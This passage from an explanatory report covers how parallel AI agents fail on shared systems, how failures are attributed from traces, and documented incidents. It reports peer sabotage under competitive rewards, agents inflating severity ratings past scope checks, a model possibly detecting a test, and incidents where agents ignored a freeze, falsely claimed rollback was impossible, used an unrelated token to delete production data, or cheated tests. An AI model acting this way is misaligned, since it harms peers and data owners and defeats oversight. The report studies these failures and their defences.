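Companies should start by giving each agent its own credentials, because a database can't apply different limits to agents it can't distinguish. After that, they don't need to narrow every permission for each task. The data specialist could keep standing read access to sales records with little risk if payroll questions go to a different agent. The agent that orders the new hinges should get a token that is limited to one supplier and a maximum amount and expires the same day.

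## What goes wrong when agents work in parallel on shared systems?

Agents that work at the same time can harm one another's work in three ways. They can compete for a resource that only some of them can use at once, make incompatible changes to shared files or systems, or rely on another agent's incorrect output. All three can happen even when the models are competent and there is no attacker. In a coding test from November 2026, a single agent completed both of two conflicting tasks 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so 16% of the time. In another experiment from that month, some agents sabotaged a peer's work when they stood to gain from it.

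In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the best-known catalogue of multi-agent failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 modes in three groups. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of results. They derived the modes from 150 recorded runs in a collection of more than 1,600 from seven software frameworks. The models were from the GPT-4 era, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Newer experiments isolate particular causes, including several that arise only when agents work in parallel.

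### Competition for a shared resource

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, put many agents to work on one project and had them choose tasks through a shared file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it, and the others couldn't change it until that agent released the lock. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. More prompting didn't help, according to a later post by Cursor. The company ended up with planner agents that created tasks for separate workers, as Willison reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

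Locks work badly for agents because agents are slow. A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons between reading a file and changing it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested standard locking on ten workloads in which agents needed the same resources. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for another to release a resource. The work finished only 4% faster than when the agents took turns.

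The usual alternative to taking turns is to let every agent proceed and make one start again if their work conflicts. This was slightly slower and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each restart threw away minutes of reasoning.

### Conflicting changes to shared state

Anthropic had a group of agents work in parallel to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The agents worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' changes. InfoQ (2026) reported that Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, got around this by having each agent use GCC, an established compiler, for part of the work.

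Agents can also conflict without editing the same thing. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's online services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them to take a small share of customer traffic at the next release.

Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed. Agent B read the service's current version at 4.5 seconds and made the copy at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy was still on the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. Assigning each agent separate objects to change wouldn't have helped, because they were already changing separate objects. Across the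 ten workloads, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in 13% of trials.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example from code. One agent speeds up a price lookup by keeping copies of recent prices, and makes the existing update function delete a copy when its price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the copies. Both changes work alone, and they merge without warning. But after the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the lookup still returns 100.

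*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents handle such overlaps, using 155 pairs of coding tasks built from real software projects. In a conflicting pair, both tasks change the same code in ways that software can't simply merge, although one solution can satisfy both. In a complementary pair, the two pieces of code must fit together, for example by using the same name and data format. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both tasks on the 85 pairs it attempted. Cost is in tokens, weighted by price, relative to one agent doing both tasks.

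| Arrangement | Conflicting pairs | Complementary pairs | Cost on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| An orchestrator gives each task to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents in parallel, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
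| Two agents in parallel, told to agree on each change | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on conflicting pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets of tests. On complementary pairs, the code usually merged but then failed because the two halves used different names or data formats.

Agents tended to discuss the right topics but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. The best messaging arrangement reached 32% on conflicting pairs, at more than twice the cost of a single agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar gap with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents working together succeeded about half as often as one agent alone, so the problem has persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

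The orchestrator's 58% is encouraging for a system like the enterprise assistant, where one orchestrator receives the sales manager's whole question and can plan around conflicts. But the score fell further across six combinations of open-weight models and agent software, from an average of 60% for one agent to 46% for an orchestrator. The much lower parallel scores are more relevant when employees in different departments each send an agent into the same system and no orchestrator receives all the requests.

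Having agents take turns is the simplest remedy, but the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs on conflicting pairs. Across both kinds of pairs, showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwrites from 15% of handoffs to 30%. These agents often treated their predecessor's edits as failed attempts at their own task. Taking turns also gives up the time saved by parallel work.

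A company can instead schedule only the overlapping tasks. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, compares this with warning agents about conflicts as they occur. Across nine scripted scenarios, warnings reduced merge conflicts only from 13 to 12 because they often arrived after the edit. Scheduling eliminated the conflicts, but it requires knowing beforehand what each task will change, which is harder outside scripted scenarios.

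When nobody can know that, agents can repair conflicts as they work. Lyu and colleagues' system alerts an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent redoes only the affected steps. The system's correctness was within 5% of that achieved when agents took turns, and it was 1.4 times as fast. A shared log of who is doing what may be enough to prevent duplicate work. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) found that such a log, Sarkar's own tool, cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero.

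These tests don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that would collide. But overlapping work is common. Of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents submitted to popular open-source projects, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's, according to figures cited in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026).

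Overlap does not always lead to failure, though. Xia and colleagues found that 97% of runs failed after merging when the tasks were designed to interfere, but only one of 834 failed when they used pairs of tasks from real, accepted pull requests. Reviewers may already have removed the conflicts from those pull requests, so the failure rate for unreviewed work could be much higher.

### Reliance on a wrong output

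In an example from *Maat* (2026), one agent invents a discount and the next puts it on an invoice. The invoice's format and arithmetic are correct, so checking them would not catch the mistake. The outdated sales totals in the folding-chair example spread the same way.

An agent could catch such errors by going back to the source, but agents rarely do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and identified 20 failure modes. No agent in these runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents reran calculations, but that wouldn't reveal that the sales table was out of date.

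The agents in charge also filed their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some said a document was "not provided" when they had never contacted the agent that had it.

These agents worked for different people or organizations and couldn't open each other's files, so checking was harder than it would be inside one company. Even so, a company shouldn't count on its agents to check each other unprompted. It could use an ordinary program to reject any sales total that arrives without the date of the latest record, which would have stopped the folding-chair error at the first handoff.

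### How errors compound over many steps

Suppose a job takes 75 steps, every step must succeed, and nobody checks the work. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p⁷⁵. That is about 69% when p is 99.5%, and about 47% when p is 99%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent, and in real systems they aren't. *GraphFlow* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a clinical workflow, where an observed success rate of 97.08% per call would give about a 74% chance that ten calls all succeed. But an outage can make many calls fail in the same run, so more of the other runs finish without errors than the formula predicts. Retrying failed calls also raises the share of runs that succeed. The formula is least informative about damage, because it counts a wrong total as one failed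 job whether it misleads one later agent or twenty.

Checking each step changes the calculation. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the success rate of a checked step as

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the share of errors the checker catches and r is the share of those it repairs. The checker also flags a share f of correct steps by mistake, and spoils a share b of those while trying to fix them. Replacing p with p′ gives these results for 75 steps:

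| Check on every step | 99% per step | 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 69% |
| Catches 20% of errors and repairs 75% of those | 53% | 73% |
| Catches 90% of errors and repairs 90% of those | 87% | 93% |
| Catches 20%, repairs 75% of those, and spoils 1% of correct steps | 25% | 34% |

A weak check therefore helps a little, but it is worse than no check if it spoils too much correct work. When agents get 99% of steps right, the checker in the second row is worth having only if it spoils fewer than about one in 660 correct steps.

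The 20% and 75% are rough measurements by Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, of its own product's work on 400 spreadsheet tasks. They apply to whole tasks rather than steps, so the table shows how checking works but can't predict any particular system's success rate. Leni's checker rescued six tasks and spoiled none. When the model that produced the spreadsheets checked its own work, it rescued only two. These numbers are small, but they support using a separate checker, ideally one that recalculates the result from the source.

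### When an agent sabotages a peer

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied a more troubling form of competition, in which one agent deliberately interferes with another's work. Two agents running the same model shared a simulated company system. Each agent had a written assignment, but the system also let it act on the other agent's work. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere.

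Kanchi counts a violation, or "crossing", when an agent changes something that belongs to its peer through an action the system permits but the agent's instructions don't assign. A program found the crossings by comparing the logs with the written assignments, so the count didn't depend on a model's judgement or on guesses about intent.

In the main experiment, each agent had to get a software release through its own pipeline of jobs within 12 rounds. Both pipelines needed machines from the same limited pool. Either agent could cancel the other's jobs or restart its pipeline, which would reduce the other's score from 100 to 0. The reward for agent A was

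R = (1 − λ) × S_A + λ × (50 + (S_A − S_B) / 2)

where S_A and S_B are the two agents' scores and λ sets how much the comparison between them matters. Suppose λ is 1, and A expects to miss the deadline while B meets it. A's reward would be 50 + (0 − 100) / 2, or 0. If A cancels one of B's jobs, both scores are 0 and A's reward rises to 50, although A has released nothing. If A were going to succeed as well, the sabotage would raise its reward from 50 to 100. With λ at 0, A is rewarded only for its own score and gains nothing by harming B.

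Kanchi varied three conditions: whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the list of possible actions shown to the agent included acting on the peer's pipeline, and whether the prompt stated what that action would achieve. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations with three models. The agents had the tool for acting on the peer in every episode, even when the list left that action out. The table shows how many episodes out of 52 had a crossing.

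| Reward | Action on the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or competitive | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The first row combines four conditions that had no crossings. Neither permission alone nor permission plus a motive therefore led to sabotage here. Stating the payoff significantly increased crossings under competition for all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5. In 88% of the crossings in the release system, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the peer in its reasoning.

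But leaving an action off the list isn't a reliable safeguard. In a smaller test in a second system, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes when the action wasn't listed. Kanchi's summary of that test, however, reports that no model did.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, crossed in none of 100 episodes. Some of those episodes didn't list the action or state its payoff, and older models seldom crossed under those conditions either. The fairest comparison is a test in the second system with the payoff stated. Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten episodes of that test, and the newer models crossed in none of ten. With so few episodes, the newer models' true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

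The newer models usually gave harm or unfairness as their reason for declining, and mentioned ownership or scope in only about 28% of cases. They might be less careful about crossing those limits when doing so seemed harmless. Opus 5.5 may also have detected that it was being tested.

### Enforcing scope and preventing harm

The second system was a queue of security incidents. Each agent had to resolve one incident before a deadline and needed a turn in a shared escalation slot. The slot went to the incident with the higher severity rating. Both agents could finish on time if they followed the rules. An agent could delay its peer by lowering the rating of the peer's incident, which counted as a crossing. It could also exaggerate the rating of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit.

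Kanchi tested two defences with 40 episodes per model. One was a simple program that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller language model that checked each proposed action against the list of assignments, then allowed or blocked it. Without a defence, agents crossed in 27 episodes with Sonnet 4.5, 24 with DeepSeek and 3 with GLM-5. Both defences blocked every crossing, although the program was certain to because it applied the same rule that defined a crossing.

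Missed deadlines are a more informative measure. Without a defence, the peer missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 with DeepSeek. With either defence, it missed at most one. With the program, both agents finished in every episode. Enforcing scope therefore prevented nearly all the harm, and the program did so without extra model calls.

But neither defence could stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident. This still happened in a few episodes, and in one of them it made the peer miss its deadline. Both defences checked whose incident an action named, but not how the action would affect anyone else. The smaller model even blocked an action that Kanchi had constructed to help the peer.

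An agent can stay within its scope and still cause harm. Muruaga's gateway has a similar weakness with payments. To catch an agent that exaggerates severity, a company needs evidence the agent doesn't control, such as a count of affected customers from a separate monitoring system. It also needs a rule for what severity the evidence justifies, which is hard to write when an agent may have a good reason to raise it.

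### How closely the experiments resemble company use

The wide permissions in Kanchi's experiments are realistic. At most of the companies VentureBeat surveyed, some agents share credentials, and a shared login usually allows more than any one task requires. For convenience, developers might also build a tool that lists every job in a project and can cancel or restart each one, without considering whose jobs they are.

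The competitive reward is much less typical. A company normally wants both releases to go out and has little reason to tell an agent that its score falls when a colleague's agent succeeds. It could do so by accident, for instance by ranking support agents by the number of tickets they close. With independent rewards, crossings occurred in at most 6 of 52 episodes, even when the prompt stated the payoff.

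The main experiment also can't show that an agent with a workable honest plan would choose sabotage instead, because the agent that started behind never completed its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes. Kanchi showed by simulation that an ideal player could finish on time. The experiment involved only two agents at a time, and the models that crossed most often were no longer current by November 2026.

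Kanchi also doubts that companies can narrow permissions to each task. But the program that blocked every crossing did much the same thing by checking each action against the current assignments. A company whose ticket system already records who owns each incident could use those records for the same check. The check would be harder to apply to a shared document or a customer account that several agents legitimately change.

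Parallel coding agents and Kanchi's competing agents also call for different remedies. The coding agents had no incentive to interfere with each other, and mostly failed because neither had enough information about the other's task. An orchestrator with access to both tasks helps with that, but a scope check wouldn't, because both agents may be authorized to edit the same file. For agents that compete over a queue or a pool of machines, the easiest precautions are to reward them for the shared result and to list only the actions they have been assigned.

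## Why is it hard to tell which agent caused a failure?

The error a user notices often comes several steps after the mistake that caused it, and by default, tracing software doesn't record what each agent read. In tests on failed runs, the best published methods identified the right agent in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. They found the exact step in 55% of the shorter runs and 33% of the longer ones. These tests use only runs already known to have failed, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a harmful run that looked successful.

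### What a trace contains

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent system's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for recording what software does. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a trace consists of spans. Each span covers one unit of work, such as a call to an agent or a database query, and records details such as its name and its start and end times. All the spans from one request share a trace ID. Each span carries the ID of its parent, the span it belongs under, so a tracing tool can draw the request as a tree.

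In the folding-chair example, the sales manager's question would be the first span. Under it would come the orchestrator's work, then the calls to the three specialists, with the database query under the data specialist. If a specialist runs on another server, the orchestrator's request can carry the trace ID in a header, as OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes, so the specialist's spans join the same tree. The forty-minute forecasting job may start later, with its own trace. A developer can connect the two traces with a link, but links are optional.

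The tree shows which agent called which, but not whose output an agent used. The data specialist and the code specialist both sit under the orchestrator, so the tree doesn't show that the sales totals went from one to the other. An investigator has to read the messages to find that out.

The messages may be missing from the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tracing software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. The remaining information, according to its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, includes the agent's name and version, the model and the number of tokens. The query on the outdated sales table would appear as a span with the default status, "Unset", which means it finished without an error.

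OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content separately and put only a reference to it in the trace. The company can then restrict who reads the content. The enterprise assistant would need this protection, because a full trace of the knowledge specialist's work would contain a second copy of the confidential audit.

### What a full trace still doesn't explain

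Even if the company records everything, a log in time order mixes together the steps of twenty subagents working at once. Span IDs can separate them, but somebody still has to read twenty accounts of the work, mostly in ordinary prose. Searching for an error code, which often works for a conventional program, may not find the failure, because the agent at fault may have written only that the data looks complete.

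The origin of a failure is harder to find when agents reuse each other's output. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, describes how one invented fact or misrouted message can pass through several rounds of work and set off further failures that hide where it began. By the time those failures appear, several agents may have repeated the invented fact, which makes it look well supported.

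Engineers often investigate a fault by running the program again with the same input. Agents may not make the same choices the second time, because models usually pick their words partly at random and the websites or databases they read may have changed. A second run that succeeds therefore doesn't show that the fault is fixed.

A request may also cross several suppliers' platforms. The median company in VentureBeat's August survey had three. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warned in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that proprietary field names tie a company to one tracing tool, and that tools described as following the OpenTelemetry standard may record the same data differently. The standard's shared names for agent data are still unfinished and had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.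 An outside agent reached through A2A can also keep its internal work private, and the trace then stops at the supplier's boundary.

A gap in the record is easy to misread. An empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, as a November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's *Blog* pointed out.

### Failure attribution in a short trace

Failure attribution means finding which agent, at which step, caused a failed run. Here is a simplified trace of the folding-chair request:

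| Step | Agent | What it read | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The manager's question | A request for monthly returns |
| 2 | Data specialist | The request | A database query |
| 3 | Data specialist | Rows that stop in May | Monthly totals, without the date of the latest row |
| 4 | Code specialist | The totals | A forecast that is too low |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The forecast | A confident answer with the wrong cost |

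The data specialist caused the error at step 3, but the manager sees it at step 5. Someone working backwards might blame the code specialist because its forecast is the first obviously wrong number, even though its arithmetic was correct. If the trace kept only the last column, an investigator could not tell whether the data specialist had left out a date or had never received one.

The two main benchmarks define the responsible step differently. Who&When, published in 2025, looks for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark, looks for the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed:

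t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. Taken literally, this rule would often blame an agent that acted very late, because a later agent might always happen to recheck the data and catch an earlier mistake. The benchmark therefore counts a mistake as recoverable only if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it.

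Suppose the orchestrator has instructions to reject undated totals. Under TraceElephant's rule, the blame moves to the orchestrator, which missed the last chance to recover, but it stays with the data specialist under Who&When's rule, because a dated summary would have prevented the failure. Both answers are reasonable, and an engineer would probably want to fix both agents.

### How much a full trace helps

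*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from 380 runs of three systems on public research, web and software tasks. Captain-Agent assembles a team for each task, and Magentic-One has a fixed orchestrator with specialists. The third system, SWE-Agent, is a single agent, but the paper counts its planning and tool-use modules as separate components, so a fifth of the cases involve only one agent.

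A diagnosing agent then tried to find the cause of each failure. It could open the inputs and outputs of any step and had the correct answer to the task. The experimenters repeated the test with parts of the trace removed. Metadata here means the agents' prompts and tools and the system's design.

| What the diagnosing agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and the ability to re-run steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
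| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing inputs and metadata lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points for agents and for steps, but accuracy for steps was already low, so it fell by nearly half. An investigator can often guess the agent from the kind of mistake, but to find the step, they have to know what each agent had read by then.

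For the re-run test, the diagnosing agent named up to three suspect steps. The experimenters replayed the run up to each of these steps, changed the instructions to avoid the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. They stopped there because later random variation would have made the result hard to interpret. Step accuracy improved by about six correct answers in 220 runs, which is weak evidence that re-running helps.

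A company often won't have the correct answer while it is investigating. Without it, the diagnosing agent's accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The diagnosing agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may do better.

Early mistakes were especially hard to locate in Magentic-One. The diagnosing agent found the right step in only 8% of cases when the mistake came early in the run, compared with 52% when it came late. Most of the system's failures began early, often with a bad first plan from the orchestrator, which may look sensible until the work based on it fails.

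People find the task difficult too. Three experts labelled the failed runs, and Chen and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for which step. The experts then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible, but the experts agreed too well for this to explain most of a 70% error rate.

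### Why structuring the log helps

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a model attributes failures better from an organized trace than from a raw log. It used the 184 failed runs in Who&When. Of these, 126 are "algorithm-generated", from teams that Captain-Agent assembled automatically, and 58 are "hand-crafted", from Magentic-One's fixed team. The hand-crafted runs average about 29 model calls, compared with about 10 for the algorithm-generated runs.

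In the first stage of their method, a builder agent groups the steps of a failed run into actions and records what each action received and produced. If a later action reused an earlier one's output in a way connected with the failure, the builder draws an arrow from the earlier action to the later one and notes what the later action inherited and how that went wrong. A critic then checks the resulting graph against the log. In the second stage, another agent starts from a suspicious action and follows the arrows backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if the original log supports it.

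For the folding chair, the graph would have an arrow from the data specialist's totals to the forecast, and another from the forecast to the final answer. The ordinary tree of spans has neither arrow. By following them, the reader could trace the wrong cost back to the undated totals without searching everything in between.

With Claude Opus 5, this method found the right step in 55.2% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.3% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 46.4% and 22.4% when the model worked from the raw log. Among intermediate versions tested on the algorithm-generated runs, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent gave 48.8%, and a simpler influence graph gave 52.0%. On the same runs, the model scored only 50.4% when it received the full adaptive graph in a single prompt, so much of the final gain came from letting it choose which parts of the log to open.

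Structuring the log helped weaker models far more than stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when the log grouped consecutive steps by agent, which added no new evidence. With the full method, all four models tested scored between 53% and 55%. A company that already has a good model may therefore gain little from a better one until it improves how it presents the log.

The method came within three steps of the labelled cause in 84% of the algorithm-generated runs. Getting that close narrows an engineer's search considerably in a long log, but many of these runs were so short that three steps either way covered much of the log.

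Who&When records only outputs, so the method had to infer what each agent had read. Bakish and colleagues expect complete inputs to help, which would fit the TraceElephant results, but they didn't test this. Building and checking the graph also uses more tokens than reading the log once, so the method makes most sense for the failures that are most important to explain.

### Newer results from October 2026

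*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the final wrong answer and traces the information behind it backwards. The method then goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat work without progress. The method then picks up to four possible causes and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

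The table compares the methods on Who&When, without access to the correct answers.

| Method and model | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Raw log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
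| Error propagation, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Liao and colleagues describe their step accuracy as the best so far on both sets, but they didn't compare it with Adaptive Influence Graphs, which scored higher on the algorithm-generated runs. On the 58 hand-crafted runs, their method identified the correct step in 19 and Adaptive Influence Graphs in 17. With so few runs, neither method is clearly better on that set.

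Removing the search for loops lowered step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 50.0% to 33.3%. A method that looks only for bad information can miss a loop, because a loop may contain no false statement to trace, only the same failed search repeated ten times.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no trace, for example because an employee pasted an agent's answer into a report or a supplier deleted its logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the record into the text itself, using a form of watermarking called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses. A reader can't see the resulting pattern, but an auditor who holds all the keys can test for it.

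The auditor gives every token a score for each agent and averages the scores over a sliding window:

f(t, a) = (1 / w) × (x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a))

Here x_j(a) measures how well the token at position j matches agent a's key, and w is the length of the window. The agent with the highest average probably wrote the text in that window. A marked change in the top-scoring agent's lead suggests that another agent took over.

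In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text got less than a third right. Watermarking did not significantly affect accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

Implicit tracing was less useful for finding the cause of a failure. In one test on Who&When, removing the agents' names cut accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 54.3% to 4.2%, and implicit tracing raised it to 24.5%. Recovering who wrote each passage barely helped to find the step where the mistake occurred, with accuracy of 10.7% compared with 9.7% without the method.

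Another limitation is that the watermark identifies the agent that wrote the text, which may not be the agent that supplied the facts. In the enterprise assistant, for example, the orchestrator writes the whole final answer, so the watermark would identify the orchestrator even though the outdated totals came from the data specialist.

Every agent also has to cooperate, and the company needs control over how the model selects its words, which customers of closed models usually lack. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could remove or forge it. The method would therefore be poor evidence against an agent whose owner had a reason to cheat, though it could help partners who trust one another but don't want to share logs.

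### Proving who authorized an action

An engineer debugging a failed task wants to know what to change, while an auditor may need to know who authorized an action, and the two questions can have different answers. If the company orders too few hinges because of the outdated forecast, the data specialist caused the error, but the sales manager may have approved the order.

To establish that approval, the auditor needs to know who made the request, which agent placed the order, what limits applied at the time, who approved the order, and which supplier and amount the approver saw. OpenTelemetry's standard fields for a tool call include the tool's name, an ID for the call and, optionally, its inputs and result. None of them records who authorized the call. A company can add a field for this, but a name in an ordinary log proves little if the agent or a dishonest administrator could have written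 it there.

Tracing systems may also save storage by keeping only a sample of requests. A sample is often enough to find common faults, but it may not include the one disputed order. Muruaga's gateway comes closer to an audit record because it keeps a signed account of each agent's authority and blocks actions when it can't reach the audit log.

An audit record can be much smaller than a debugging trace because it doesn't need to include every document the agents read or every draft they wrote. A company could permanently keep a signed record of every order, payment and deletion, and keep the full traces for a few weeks. This would partly answer Forrester's concern that logging every autonomous action for an auditor costs too much.

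Automated attribution shouldn't replace such a record. Bakish and colleagues warn against treating their method's results as a definitive assignment of blame. The method named the wrong agent in 29% of algorithm-generated runs and 36% of hand-crafted ones. An engineer choosing where to look first can tolerate that error rate, but it is far too high for deciding which supplier should pay for a loss.

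### What the benchmarks leave out

Both benchmarks assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so they provide little evidence about the parallel failures described earlier, such as the trial copy left on a bad version in the live cluster. Neither agent in that case made a mistake in isolation, so it may be wrong to look for a single agent and step to blame. In some newer research, a failure can have several defensible attributions, which seems more realistic.

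The tasks also come from public tests with known answers or automatic checks. Companies' traces may be longer and may be missing confidential parts, and an attacker may have tried to mislead whoever reads them.

The most serious omission is harmful runs that look successful. Chen and colleagues excluded the 160 runs that completed their tasks, and Who&When contains only failures. An agent that finishes its assignment by cancelling a peer's job would pass a test of its own task. So would the patching agent that installs the update and deletes the firewall logs as instructed. An OpenTelemetry trace of either run could contain no spans with an error status.

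Attribution methods can't on their own find harmful runs that were reported as successful, because they assume a failure occurred and only identify which agent caused it. They might well blame an agent even when the run succeeded, and the benchmarks don't measure how often that happens. A company has to detect the harm another way, for example by regularly choosing a few runs reported as successful and comparing what the agents changed with what they were assigned to change.

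## What incidents have there been, and what do they show?

Most of the documented company incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved a single agent with more access than its task required, and the usual harm was deleted data. The best-documented case of many agents causing harm together happened in July 2026, during an AI developer's own tests. These incidents are therefore good evidence that companies give agents too much access, but much weaker evidence about failures that only multi-agent systems can have.

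### The main cases

In the table, "laboratory" means an evaluation of an AI developer's models. The other cases happened in companies' real work.

| Date | Case | Setting | Agents | What set it off | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SaaStr, on Replit | Company | One | The agent ignored a freeze on changes | Loss of a production database, later restored |
| December 2025 | AWS Cost Explorer | Company | One | Disputed | Interruption of one service in one region |
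| From January 2026 | Anthropic | Laboratory | One in each run | A test environment with an open internet connection | Unauthorized access to outside systems |
| February 2026 | DataTalks.Club | Company | One | An outdated file | Loss of a production database, restored a day later |
| February 2026 | Cline | Company | One | An outside attacker | An unauthorized software release |
| April 2026 | PocketOS | Company | One | A credential that didn't work | Loss of a production database, later restored |
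| July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Laboratory | About 1,200 | Attempts to cheat on a test | Unauthorized access to both companies' systems |
| October 2026 | Swedish television show | Company | One | Unclear | Reported loss of a finished season |

### Deleted databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes the three database deletions. In one, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. During a freeze on code changes, the agent deleted the production database and wrongly told him a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback restored the data.

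A coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, when it ran a command that destroys everything listed in a file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database and its automatic backups. AWS support still had another copy. The agent acted on an outdated record, as with the sales table in the folding-chair example, but here the result was obvious at once.

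PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. The agent found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

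The hosting company, Railway, gave a somewhat different account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway had recovered all the data. The token had the broadest of Railway's four access levels. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

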